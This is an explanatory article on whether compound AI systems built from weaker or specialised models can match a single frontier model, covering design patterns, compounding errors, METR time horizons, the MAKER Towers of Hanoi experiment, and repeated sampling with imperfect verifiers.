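# Can composed AI systems match a single frontier model on complex tasks?

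## What composed AI systems are and what it means to match a single model

A composed AI system, also called a compound AI system, combines several models, tools or databases to do a task that none of them would do alone. For example, a simple customer-service program might look up the returns policy in a database before a language model drafts the reply. Microsoft's MDASH, which searches software for security flaws, is a more elaborate system. The alternative is to give the whole task to one very capable model.

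Whether a system of weaker or more specialised parts can match a single frontier model on complex work is partly a question of cost, but it also bears on policy. A few companies make the most capable models, and people often express the capability gap between two developers' best systems in months. If a system of ordinary parts can do the same work as the best model, rival developers and attackers may be closer behind than a ranking of individual models suggests.

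### Models, tools and harnesses

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these parameters so that the model predicts the next piece of text from the text before it, and further training adjusts it to answer questions and follow instructions. On its own, a model takes in text and returns text. It cannot run a program or open a file, and it keeps nothing from one call to the next. A frontier model is one of the most capable general models available at a given time. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

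A tool is a program, such as a search engine, calculator or debugger, that a model can use by writing a request in an agreed format. The code around the model, called the harness or scaffold, runs the tool and puts the result into the model's next input. The harness also supplies instructions, stores notes and repeats the cycle until the task ends or the budget runs out. A model running in this loop is called an agent. A single-model agent has tools but no other models. For example, to fix a broken program, it reads the code, edits a line, runs the tests, reads the error message and edits again.

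Definitions of composed AI systems differ mainly in breadth. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2025), a survey of the field, includes any integration of language models with outside components such as retrievers (which fetch documents), agents and tools. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic, 2026) also requires explicit control logic, meaning code that determines which component handles an input, what context that component receives and how the results are combined.

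In a single-model agent, one model makes every judgment and the tools do only what it requests. In a composed system, the work passes between several models, or through databases and checkers that a designer has built into the process. An agent that starts five copies of itself and merges their answers is therefore a composed system. The broadest definition also counts one model with a search engine as a compound system, but it is little help in asking whether composition can substitute for a strong model, because both sides of the comparison would then be composed.

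A mixture-of-experts model is a single network, not a composed system, despite its name. It contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a gate that activates a few of them for each piece of input. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a 2017 translation system whose gate chose among thousands of experts, a design that can raise a network's capacity a hundredfold or more with little extra computation. The experts' specialities emerged during training and were peculiar blends of grammar and meaning rather than subjects such as chemistry or law. Developers routinely replace a composed system's components with better ones from other suppliers, but they cannot do this with the experts, because the experts learn together with the gate.

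### Four ways of joining components

Gravara and colleagues sort existing practice into eight design patterns. Four basic forms account for most of this practice, and the remaining patterns, such as a filter that blocks unsafe output, fit inside them.

In a pipeline, each stage passes its output to the next. For example, when a tenant asks how much notice she must give, a search index returns the ten most relevant passages of law, a model drafts an answer from them, and a second model checks whether each passage supports the sentence that cites it. The second model is a verifier, which is anything that accepts or rejects an output, such as a test, a crash detector, a proof checker or another model.

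A pool runs several models, or several copies of one model with different instructions, on the same task in parallel and then merges their outputs. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026), in *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, give the example of a designer who builds a reading list by telling each copy to concentrate on a different topic. The designer then takes either the union of the lists, which covers more, or the intersection, which drops any reference that only one copy produced. In a mathematical model of such pools, they prove that, however clumsy the original instructions are, merging extends what a designer can get from the underlying model only if it does at least one of three things: produces an output that no copy could have produced, combines several narrow outputs into one with a wider mix of qualities, or blends outputs that are each at a limit of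 the model's abilities into one that lies within those limits.

A cascade saves money by trying a cheap model first and passing only the hard cases to a more expensive one. On 100 grade-school mathematics problems, Gravara and colleagues found that a small open-weight model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, solved 78%, while the rest needed models that cost up to 100 times as much per question. If the large model costs the full 100 times as much and a flawless check picks out the small model's wrong answers, the cascade spends 100 units on first attempts and 2,200 on the 22 failures. The total is 2,300, compared with 10,000 for sending every problem to the large model. Real checks accept some wrong answers, which lowers accuracy, and reject some right ones, which raises the cost. A router, a close relative of the cascade, picks a model before any model attempts the problem. This avoids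 paying for failed first attempts, but a hard problem sent to a weak model is not passed on to a stronger one.

The most flexible form has an orchestrator, a component that splits the task, hands out the parts to workers and assembles the results. To compare the pension rules of ten countries, an orchestrating model might assign one country to each of ten workers and write the comparison from their short reports. It can divide each request differently, whereas a pipeline follows stages that its designer set in advance. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan cite the AI company Anthropic's multi-agent research system as a working example.

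These forms can be nested, so a pipeline can have a pool at one stage and a cascade at the next. Gravara and colleagues point out that two systems with the same layout can differ in accuracy, speed and cost, depending on their models and settings. An experiment on "composition" therefore always tests one particular configuration, and a poor result may mean only that the designer chose the models or settings badly.

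### What counts as a match

In case studies on object detection, question answering and mathematical reasoning, Gravara and colleagues built composed systems that came within 2.5 to 4 percentage points of a single model's accuracy, with up to 60% less delay and up to 71% lower cost. They describe the performance as comparable, but whether it amounts to a match depends on the use. If a single model is right 95% of the time and a composed system 91%, errors nearly double, from 5 in a hundred to 9. A firm sorting customer e-mails may accept the extra errors to save time and money, but a team searching a web browser for exploitable flaws may not, because those errors could fall on the hard cases that justify paying for a frontier model. On a small test, a 4-point difference can also be due to chance, since a score near 80% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 4 points.

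The word "match" also leaves open what the strong model may use. In some experiments, a composed system with weak components competes with a strong model limited to a single call and no tools. If the composed system wins, this shows that structure can make up for a difference in model strength, but few people with a hard task would use a strong model that way.

A stricter comparison tests the same weak components against a strong model that has its own harness, with tools, notes and repeated attempts. This is the comparison that matters for capability gaps, because a leading developer can write a harness as well as anyone else.

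Other experiments compare a system that contains a strong model with that same model alone. They measure what the structure adds to the model, but give no evidence that weaker parts could replace it. Cascades that end in a frontier model also belong in this category, because they may cut costs by three quarters but still require access to the frontier model.

Any fair comparison gives both systems the same task, starting information and budget, and scores them by the same rule. Starting information needs particular care in security work, because a model given only the function that contains a flaw has a far smaller problem than a model given a million lines of code and no hint. A pipeline's design can also contain hints if its builder knew which kind of flaw was in the test and wrote the stages to find it.

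Budget can mean money, running time or the number of attempts, and the choice can decide which system comes out ahead. An equal number of model calls favours the strong model, while an equal sum of money may pay for dozens of attempts by the weak one. The comparison should also count human effort. The number of possible configurations grows combinatorially with the number of components, so a designer who tries many of them on the test questions and reports the best has partly fitted the system to the test. Giving the strong model only one hasty prompt is the opposite mistake. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan describe two obstacles that merging can overcome: the limits of a designer's prompting and the limits of the model itself. Where prompting was the obstacle, better instructions to a single model might recover some of the gain without the extra copies.

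The scoring rule has to count false alarms, because a test that counts only the flaws found would give a perfect score to a detector that flags everything. If 5 of 100 functions contain a flaw and the detector flags all 100, its false-positive rate (the share of sound functions it wrongly flags) is 100%, and its precision (the share of flagged functions that contain a flaw) is 5%.

### Origins of the dispute

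The debate over composed systems and single models predates today's language models and began as an argument about autonomy. *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* traces it to 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that advanced AI should by default be a tool. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the user.

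The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, answered that agents would outperform such tools. His argument is partly economic, since if a human check takes up half the time of each decision, improving the rest of the process can at most double its speed. He also argues that agents can give better answers because they can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and when to consult a database. Finally, he gives a short proof that an agent with enough data to learn when action helps can equal any tool and sometimes do better, because it can always behave as a tool by refraining from action.

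Composed systems differ from Karnofsky's tools because they can act with as much autonomy as a single agent, but the short proof still applies. A strong model that can call tools and start copies of itself can run a fixed pipeline when it helps and ignore it otherwise. But the model has to judge correctly when the pipeline helps, and it cannot run components it has no access to, such as a rival's private database.

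Drexler argued for the most ambitious form of composition in a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He proposed that general intelligence could take the form of "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a bounded task, including some that coordinate the others or build new ones. His main evidence was that modern corporations do what no individual can by dividing knowledge and labour among specialists. This works because fields such as organic chemistry and financial management have little in common, either in what people must learn or in their daily work. He also sketched a way to assign tasks, in which each task and service would be a point in a high-dimensional space, with similar ones close together. A new task would go to the nearest service, and a task with no service nearby would go to a service that builds services.

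One of Drexler's supporting arguments no longer holds. He found it "difficult to imagine" what it would mean for a single system to generalise across the whole range of human knowledge, but frontier language models now do much of what he had in mind. A single model can translate, write code and answer medical questions. His point about coordination does not depend on that argument, because general models can also fill specialised roles.

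Rohin Shah (2019), in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, raised the most relevant objection here. He argued that deep learning has shown that a system trained end to end tends to outperform a structured assembly once such training becomes possible, as had already happened in computer vision and language processing. Drexler replied by e-mail that the unified agent seemed efficient only because its mechanism was hidden inside an opaque box. Shah kept his view but stated it more precisely, saying that for any given task the structured system comes first, and an integrated one gradually replaces it as computing power, data and model capacity grow. If he is right, composed systems can match a single model for a time, on tasks that the single model has not yet absorbed. One commenter questioned the dichotomy, arguing that a developer could train separate services jointly, so that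 errors in a translation service adjust the language model beneath it. The result would lie between an assembly and a single network. Shah broadly agreed.

The name "compound AI systems" comes from a 2024 post on the blog of Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research, a university laboratory. By then the idea had lost most of its connection with superintelligence and become the engineering problem of how to build a product from models, search indexes and code.

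### The argument in four premises

The case that weaker parts can match a frontier model rests on four premises.

1. The task divides into parts that the available components can do.
2. The system catches errors before they ruin the result.
3. The parts go back together without losing information that the result needs.
4. The strong model does not gain as much from the same structure.

A 300-page manual is easy to divide into chapters for translation, but a mathematical proof that depends on one unexpected idea may not be divisible at all. If no component can produce that idea, adding ten more of the same kind is unlikely to help. Much of the dispute over the first premise is about how many valuable tasks can be divided like the manual.

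The second premise depends on the verifier. A program crashing on a given input is strong evidence of a flaw, however weak the model that proposed the input. A second model's judgment is weaker evidence, particularly when the two models tend to be wrong on the same cases, as may happen if they learned from much the same text.

Combining workers' results can fail even when each result is correct. Suppose one file of a program assumes that a number is never negative, and another file occasionally sends it a negative one. If two workers each read one file, both can correctly report that they found nothing wrong, because the flaw lies in how the files interact. The orchestrator will see it only if the workers' summaries mention both the assumption and the exception. A single model with both files in its input does not depend on those summaries.

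The first three premises concern whether the composed system can do the work at all. They may be enough for it to beat a strong model used without a harness, but competing with a strong model in its own harness also requires the fourth. If the structure improves weak and strong models by the same amount, the gap between them remains. The exception is tasks with a ceiling. When two systems both find the one flaw in a program, for example, the stronger model's extra ability doesn't affect the result.

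## How errors multiply along a chain of steps

When a system divides a task into steps, a mistake at one step can spoil everything that follows. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and nothing repairs a failure, the whole chain succeeds with probability pⁿ. A chain of five steps that each succeed 90% of the time succeeds about 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and a chain of 100 steps at 99% each succeeds about 37% of the time.

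By the same formula, a system needs to succeed at each step about 99.3% of the time to have an even chance of completing 100 steps. The longest chain it can complete half the time has ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, where p is the chance of success at each step. For small error rates, this is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate, so a system that makes a tenth as many errors can complete a chain about ten times as long.

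| Success per step | 5 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 0.003% | practically 0 | 7 steps |
| 99% | 95% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |

This arithmetic applies equally to single models and composed systems, since a single model working as an agent may take hundreds of actions to fix a program. The two can differ in how often a step goes wrong and in what happens after an error.

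### LeCun's argument against long machine reasoning

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, used the formula to argue that language models cannot sustain long answers. These models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), a set of slides for a Harvard lecture, defines e as the probability that any given token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1−e)ⁿ. If e is 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of being correct, and an answer of 10,000 tokens has less than a 0.01% chance. LeCun concluded that these models are "doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He repeated the claim at a New York University seminar in September 2025, as PPC Land reported.

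The algebra is correct, and *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026), a Stanford web post, accepts it. The dispute is over whether real errors are independent, whether they can be corrected later, and whether every token matters.

LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, according to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025). If errors cluster, long chains succeed more often than pⁿ. For example, a model might get 1% of all steps wrong but make all those errors in a tenth of its tasks, where it fails one step in ten. It would complete all the other tasks, so its success rate on 100-step tasks would be 90%, compared with 37% if errors were independent at the same average rate.

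Fridman asked whether a model might correct itself while working, and many now do. A model can detect that a line it wrote contradicts an earlier one and correct it. An agent can run a program and read the error message. If a system repairs a share r of its errors before they do harm, the effective error rate per step falls from e to e(1−r), and a chain of n steps succeeds with probability (1−e(1−r))ⁿ. With a 1% error rate and 90% of errors repaired, the effective rate is 0.1%, and a 100-step chain succeeds about 90% of the time, compared with 37% without repair.

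Even with repair, the success rate still declines exponentially with the number of steps, and over 1,000 steps the same system is back to 37%. For the success rate to hold steady as tasks get longer, either the error rate or the share of errors that escape repair has to keep falling. The formula also assumes that repair never damages correct work, and whether that holds depends on the verifier's accuracy.

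As for the last assumption, many of the tokens in an answer can change without making it wrong. A writer can usually replace "large" with "big", and a programmer can name a variable in many ways. If only 20 choices in a 1,000-token answer decide whether it is correct, and the model gets each right 99% of the time, the answer is correct 82% of the time. A formal proof or a computer program has more critical choices than a letter of the same length, but much of its text could still be written differently and be correct.

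LeCun's definition of e partly allows for this, because an error that the model later corrects does not take the answer outside the set of correct answers. Under this definition, the formula can hold even if e is tiny, and the slide includes no estimate of e. LeCun also said in the lecture that such models do badly at reasoning, planning, mathematics and using tools. Later measurements of AI agents on long software tasks, all of which require tools, have made that assessment outdated.

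### METR's time horizons

The best-known of these measurements come from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that the model is predicted to complete half the time. The AI agent is typically several times faster than the expert when it succeeds. METR runs each model in a harness with tools, usually six times per task, and fits a curve of success against human time. The results therefore reflect any mistakes that a single-model agent can correct on its own.

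In early 2025 the longest horizon was 59 minutes, for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A year later it was about 12 hours, for Claude Opus 4.6 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March she thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative. The 12-hour figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few tasks in the suite are long enough to distinguish the best models.

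METR (2026) had tried to fix this in January by expanding the suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. With the new tasks, its estimate of the doubling time of horizons since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. But in May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the skills models need for AI research are advancing fast and have become more difficult to test.

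The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous writer, carried the uncertainty in human completion times through to the results, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) finds that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI systems.

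### The half-life model

An agent that can do an eight-hour task may still fail at a sixteen-hour one, even if the longer task looks like two eight-hour tasks in a row. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that the compounding formula explains this. In his model, an agent that has succeeded so far has the same chance of failing in each minute of the task, counted in human working time. Statisticians call this chance the hazard. When the hazard is constant, the chance of success falls exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is the half-life. With half-life h, the chance of completing a task of length t is 0.5 raised to the power t/h. An agent with a 50% chance of completing an eight-hour task therefore has a 25% chance of completing a sixteen-hour one.

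The half-life model also predicts the horizon at other success rates. For a half-life of h, the horizon at success rate q is h × ln(q)/ln(0.5), or about a third of the half-life for 80% success, a seventh for 90% and a seventieth for 99%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a half-life of 59 minutes, so its predicted 80% horizon is 19 minutes. METR measured 15 minutes, which Ord considered within the margin of error. The predicted 99% horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is only about 51 seconds.

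Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes. Humans fit the pattern less well. They completed about half the tasks that took an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, they would have completed 6% of twelve-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Perhaps people are better at repairing earlier errors, though Ord noted that the human data mixed people of different ability, which could produce the same result.

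He withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A reanalysis of METR's data had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, in which a shape parameter k determines how the hazard changes during a task. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. K was below 1 for every AI model and near 0.6 for most, while for humans it was about 0.37. Newer models had lower hazards throughout, but k had hardly changed over the years.

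The difference is large at high reliability. For an agent with a 12-hour half-life, a constant hazard rate implies 99% success on tasks of about ten minutes, while a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 implies 99% success only on tasks of about 37 seconds. METR's log-logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about twenty times as long. Ord concluded that the 99% horizons, which much useful work requires, are "deeply uncertain".

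### Why success curves cannot settle the matter

A falling hazard would be good news for long machine reasoning, because the longer an agent went without failing, the more likely it would be to finish. But the same curve can arise when no task has a falling hazard. Suppose half of tasks have a half-life of one hour and half have a half-life of ten hours. At one hour, the agent succeeds on 72% of tasks overall. A constant hazard would then predict 4% success at ten hours, but the actual rate is 25%, because nearly all the tasks on which the agent hasn't failed by then are the easier ones. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

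Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a Weibull curve with k below 1 is compatible with a falling, constant or rising hazard inside each task, if tasks differ enough in difficulty. METR's data indicate that they differ. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If all tasks of that length had the same constant hazard, the agent would have had roughly even odds of success on most of them.

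Zhao then used METR's repeated runs to separate the two explanations. Under a constant hazard, succeeding twice at a one-hour task should be as hard as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind. Across 20 models in METR's newer data, succeeding twice was typically as hard as succeeding once at a task about 1.6 times as long. Doubling a task's length therefore lowered an agent's chance of success more than making it do the task twice, the opposite of what would happen if the hazard fell. The result was clear enough to reject a constant hazard for some frontier models, but for none of them when Zhao kept only the newer tasks that METR had timed with human workers.

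Even the stronger results could mean either that errors become more frequent as a task goes on or that longer tasks are harder from the first step. Data that record only whether the agent finished cannot distinguish these possibilities, so Zhao used a task in which a program could check every step.

### Errors that come from length itself

Zhao tested Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on chained arithmetic. Given a starting number and two lists, the model had to multiply its previous result by an entry from one list and add an entry from the other at each step. Each 24-step task was the first half of a 48-step task. The model attempted 100 problems eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 when the task continued to step 48. A second open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger gap on tasks of 48 and 96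 steps.

The same step became less reliable inside a longer task, so p depends on the length of the task as well as on the model and the kind of step. Most of the effect on Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists in the prompt, although they added only 144 tokens. When Zhao gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a fresh task, starting from the correct value at step 24, its error rate returned to the level of a short task. This is direct evidence for dividing long work into short pieces, but a real pipeline would have to obtain the correct intermediate value, which Zhao already knew.

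In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha and colleagues (2025) wanted to measure execution separately from planning, so they gave models both the plan and the facts. Each model received a dictionary that paired words with numbers. At every turn, it was given one or more words and had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. Larger models kept the total right for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller models were nearly perfect on a single turn.

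Because errors compound, a test of single steps can hide such a difference. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% doubles the length of chain that a model completes half the time, from 69 steps to 138. Progress on short questions can therefore appear to level off while the length of task that models can finish is still growing quickly. The same reasoning counts against weak components, because a model that nearly matches a stronger one on a short benchmark may do much worse on a long task.

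Accuracy per step also fell as the runs went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues varied the number of wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more often the model erred on later turns. They called this self-conditioning, and larger models were no less prone to it. Letting a model reason before it answered reduced the effect and allowed much longer runs. In a separate test of how many steps a model could execute in one turn, GPT-5 completed more than 1,000.

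Self-conditioning matters when errors can be repaired, because a mistake that stays in the model's input can cause new ones even after it is corrected. It does not affect the strict formula, in which the first error ruins the chain. A composed system can avoid self-conditioning by giving each worker only the latest verified result and the next instruction. A single-model agent's harness can also avoid it by clearing old notes, so the benefit does not require several models.

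### A million steps without an error

Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, divided the work of solving the Towers of Hanoi as finely as possible. In this puzzle, the player must move a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution roughly doubles in length with each extra disk, so ten disks take 1,023 moves and twenty take 1,048,575.

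Their system, MAKER, used a separate language model call for each move. Each call gave the model the rule for choosing a move, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position. MAKER repeated the call until one answer led every other by a set number of votes. It also discarded replies with faults such as excessive length or the wrong format, because these replies were more likely to contain other errors. With GPT-4.1 mini, an inexpensive model well behind the frontier, and a required lead of three votes, MAKER completed all of the more than one million moves without an error.

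So few votes were enough because the error rate falls steeply as the required lead grows. Suppose each reply is wrong 0.2% of the time, all wrong replies agree with each other, and errors on separate calls are independent. The odds that the wrong answer is first to lead by k votes are then (0.002/0.998)ᵏ. With a single reply per step, a million-step chain has practically no chance of finishing without an error. Requiring a two-vote lead leaves about four errors in a million steps, so the chain succeeds less than 2% of the time. Requiring a three-vote lead cuts the error rate to about 8 in a billion and raises the success rate to 99%.

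The calculation fails if a wrong answer is more common than the right one at any step, because extra votes then make the wrong answer more likely to win. One such step would have spoiled the run, so *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* is strong evidence that the model's errors on this puzzle were random slips rather than consistent misunderstandings.

*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), a mathematical study of how errors spread between agents, interprets the result as an example of a general principle that a very deep task becomes manageable when it is divided finely and cross-checked locally. Its theory excludes debates between agents, because the messages in a debate can be persuasive and confidently wrong.

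The experiment's main limitation is that the puzzle has a known decomposition. The researchers supplied the rule that determines each move, so no model had to work out how to divide the task or what to do next. The entire state of the problem fits in a few lines, so a worker needs nothing from the earlier history. Because each step has exactly one right answer, a simple program can count votes by comparing text. In a search for security flaws, by contrast, no rule determines which function to read next, the relevant facts may be spread over thousands of files, and two correct reports of the same flaw may share little wording.

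The experiment also did not compare MAKER with a strong model in its own harness. Someone who knows the rule can print every move with a dozen-line program, and a single-model agent allowed to run code could do the same at almost no cost. The result shows that weak components can execute a very long plan reliably, but it gives little evidence about tasks where finding the plan is the hard part.

### Better steps or better repair

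A composed system can make up for weaker components with better repair, because the effective error rate is e(1−r), where e is the error rate per step and r is the share of errors repaired. If a weak model errs on 5% of steps and a strong one on 1%, the weak model's system has to repair 80% of its errors to match the strong model without repair. If the strong model's system repairs 90% of its errors, the weak model's system has to repair 98%. The amount of repair the weak model's system needs therefore depends on whether the fourth premise holds, that the strong model gains less from the same structure.

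Under the half-life model, repairing 90% of otherwise fatal errors lengthens a system's horizon tenfold. Frontier models make the same gain in about ten months at METR's doubling time of 89 days. The comparison is rough, since METR's agents already repair some of their own mistakes, but it suggests that a fixed advantage in repair would not keep a composed system ahead of stronger models for long.

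The evidence favours a composed system when people already know how to divide the work, each step is short and there is a reliable way to check intermediate results. It favours the stronger model when a step requires an idea that the weak components almost never produce. METR's typical long task is of this second kind, because it involves debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems that make sense only in light of earlier attempts.

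Much valuable work is large but isn't a chain of steps. METR does not count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, or treat searching for needles in a ten-million-word haystack as a long task, because many workers could share either job. A system that fails on 10 of the 1,000 problems still solves the other 990. Scanning a large program for flaws is partly like this, so a weak component's mistake may lose only one finding. But turning several flaws into a working attack is a chain. Each stage depends on the one before, so a small difference in reliability per step can decide whether the attack works.

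## How checking each step limits errors

A composed system can repair an error only if its verifier detects it. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. For example, anyone can confirm in a minute that a completed sudoku follows the rules, however long it took to solve. Where a check like this exists, a weak model can guess repeatedly, and the system can keep only the answers that pass.

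Checking saves the most work when it happens at every step. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. If a flawless verifier can check only the finished result, the model needs about 38,000 complete runs on average, or 3.8 million steps, to succeed once. If the verifier can check each step, the model repeats only the failed steps and finishes after about 111 steps in total. Even with a limit of three attempts per step, the model completes the task 90% of the time.

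### Repeated attempts with a reliable check

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then k independent attempts all fail with probability (1−p)ᵏ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1−(1−p)ᵏ. Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one attempt is right. A model with a 5% chance per attempt has a 40% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts and a 95% chance in 60. For small p, reaching 95% takes about 3/p attempts, so a model with a 0.1% chance per attempt needs about 3,000, while more attempts don't help a model that has no chance of success.

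*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested how much repeated sampling can improve weak models' results. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real problems reported in open-source software, the open-weight model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best system at the time, which combined GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 43% with one attempt. In the same harness, five attempts by the DeepSeek model solved 29.6%, compared with 24% for one attempt by GPT-4o, and cost less than a third as much.

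More attempts did not help every model. On competitive programming problems, the share solved by the small model Gemma-2B rose from 0.02% to 7.1% with 10,000 attempts, but eight Pythia models solved none with the same number of attempts. Brown and colleagues suspected that the Pythia models' training data contained too little code.

Newer models have long overtaken all of these, but the study still clearly shows that many attempts by a weaker model can beat one attempt by a stronger model. It does not show that they can beat a stronger model that also gets 250 attempts. The 56% also depends on an unusually helpful verifier, because a problem counted as solved if any attempt passed the same tests that determined the score. A programmer fixing a newly reported bug rarely has such tests.

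Without automatic checks to identify correct answers, most of the gain from repeated attempts disappeared. On 128 mathematics problems, the share for which Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. But the system had to choose one answer to submit, either by majority vote or with a reward model, a model trained to score answers. With the best of these methods, the share of problems answered correctly rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% over the same range.

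The coverage formula is also too optimistic when problems differ in difficulty. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reanalysed the same mathematics data and found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved an average problem 27% of the time. At that rate, the formula predicts 96% coverage after ten attempts, but actual coverage was 61% because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Extra attempts rarely help with such problems, which may be the ones for which a user would want a frontier model.

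### When the check accepts wrong answers

Most verifiers sometimes accept a wrong answer. Suppose each attempt is right with probability p, and the verifier accepts a right answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. An attempt is then right and accepted with probability tp, and wrong and accepted with probability f(1−p). The share of accepted answers that are right is tp/(tp + f(1−p)).

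If the system submits the first answer that passes the verifier, its success rate is the chance that any answer passes multiplied by the share of passing answers that are right. More attempts raise only the chance that an answer passes, so that share is a ceiling on the success rate. If each attempt has a 5% chance of being right (p) and the verifier accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones (f), the ceiling is 51%. After 60 attempts the system almost always has an answer to submit, but it is right about half the time, compared with 95% for a flawless verifier.

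The ceiling depends on the model as well as the verifier. The table gives the highest success rate that unlimited attempts can reach when the verifier accepts every right answer.

| Model's chance per attempt | Verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 84% | 98% |
| 20% | 83% | 96% | 99.6% |
| 50% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |

The weak model almost catches up with a stronger model when both use a nearly perfect verifier, but it stays far behind when the verifier is mediocre. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the general rule that, for a given verifier, a weaker model has a larger share of wrong answers among those that pass.

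*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) uses this ceiling to argue that repeated sampling cannot always raise a weak model to the level of a strong one. If a strong model's first answers are correct more often than the weak model's answers that pass the check, the weak model cannot match it, no matter how many answers it samples.

One test of the argument used two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many hidden tests to older benchmarks. The original tests served as the verifier, and the full set determined whether a program was actually correct. The weaker the model, the more of its passing programs failed the hidden tests, and some models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. In one task, a program had to return only the positive numbers in a list. One solution wrongly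 converted decimals to whole numbers but passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

More attempts can do harm if a wrong answer is worse than none. Stroebl and colleagues gave each right answer a reward of 1 and each wrong one a penalty. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that analysis, even though computing was free, and with a high enough penalty it was zero. Models solve the easy tasks within a few attempts, so answers that pass the check later come mostly from hard tasks, where wrong answers are more common. Security work can carry a high penalty, since a wrong fix may leave a flaw that an attacker can use.

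Iyengar later measured the verifier's errors differently, as the share of wrong programs that pass, and found what looks like the opposite pattern. On HumanEval+, about 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs passed the original tests, compared with only 1.5% of those by Vicuna-7B, a much weaker model. The results are compatible because GPT-4o writes far fewer wrong programs. If GPT-4o is right 85% of the time and Vicuna-7B 10% of the time, about 95% of GPT-4o's passing programs are right, compared with 88% of Vicuna-7B's. But a designer who replaces a component with a stronger model can't assume that the verifier will still catch the same share of errors.

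### Better verifiers and shared mistakes

A better verifier raises the accuracy a system can reach, and it can be built from several weaker models. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan et al., 2025) describes Weaver, a system that combines many weak judges and reward models. Weaver estimates each verifier's accuracy, mainly from how the verifiers agree and disagree with one another, and gives the more accurate ones more weight. It needs known answers for only about 1% of the questions. With Llama 3.3 70B producing the answers and verifiers of about the same size or smaller, Weaver averaged 87.7% on reasoning and mathematics tasks, compared with 86.7% for OpenAI's o3-mini, a stronger reasoning model.

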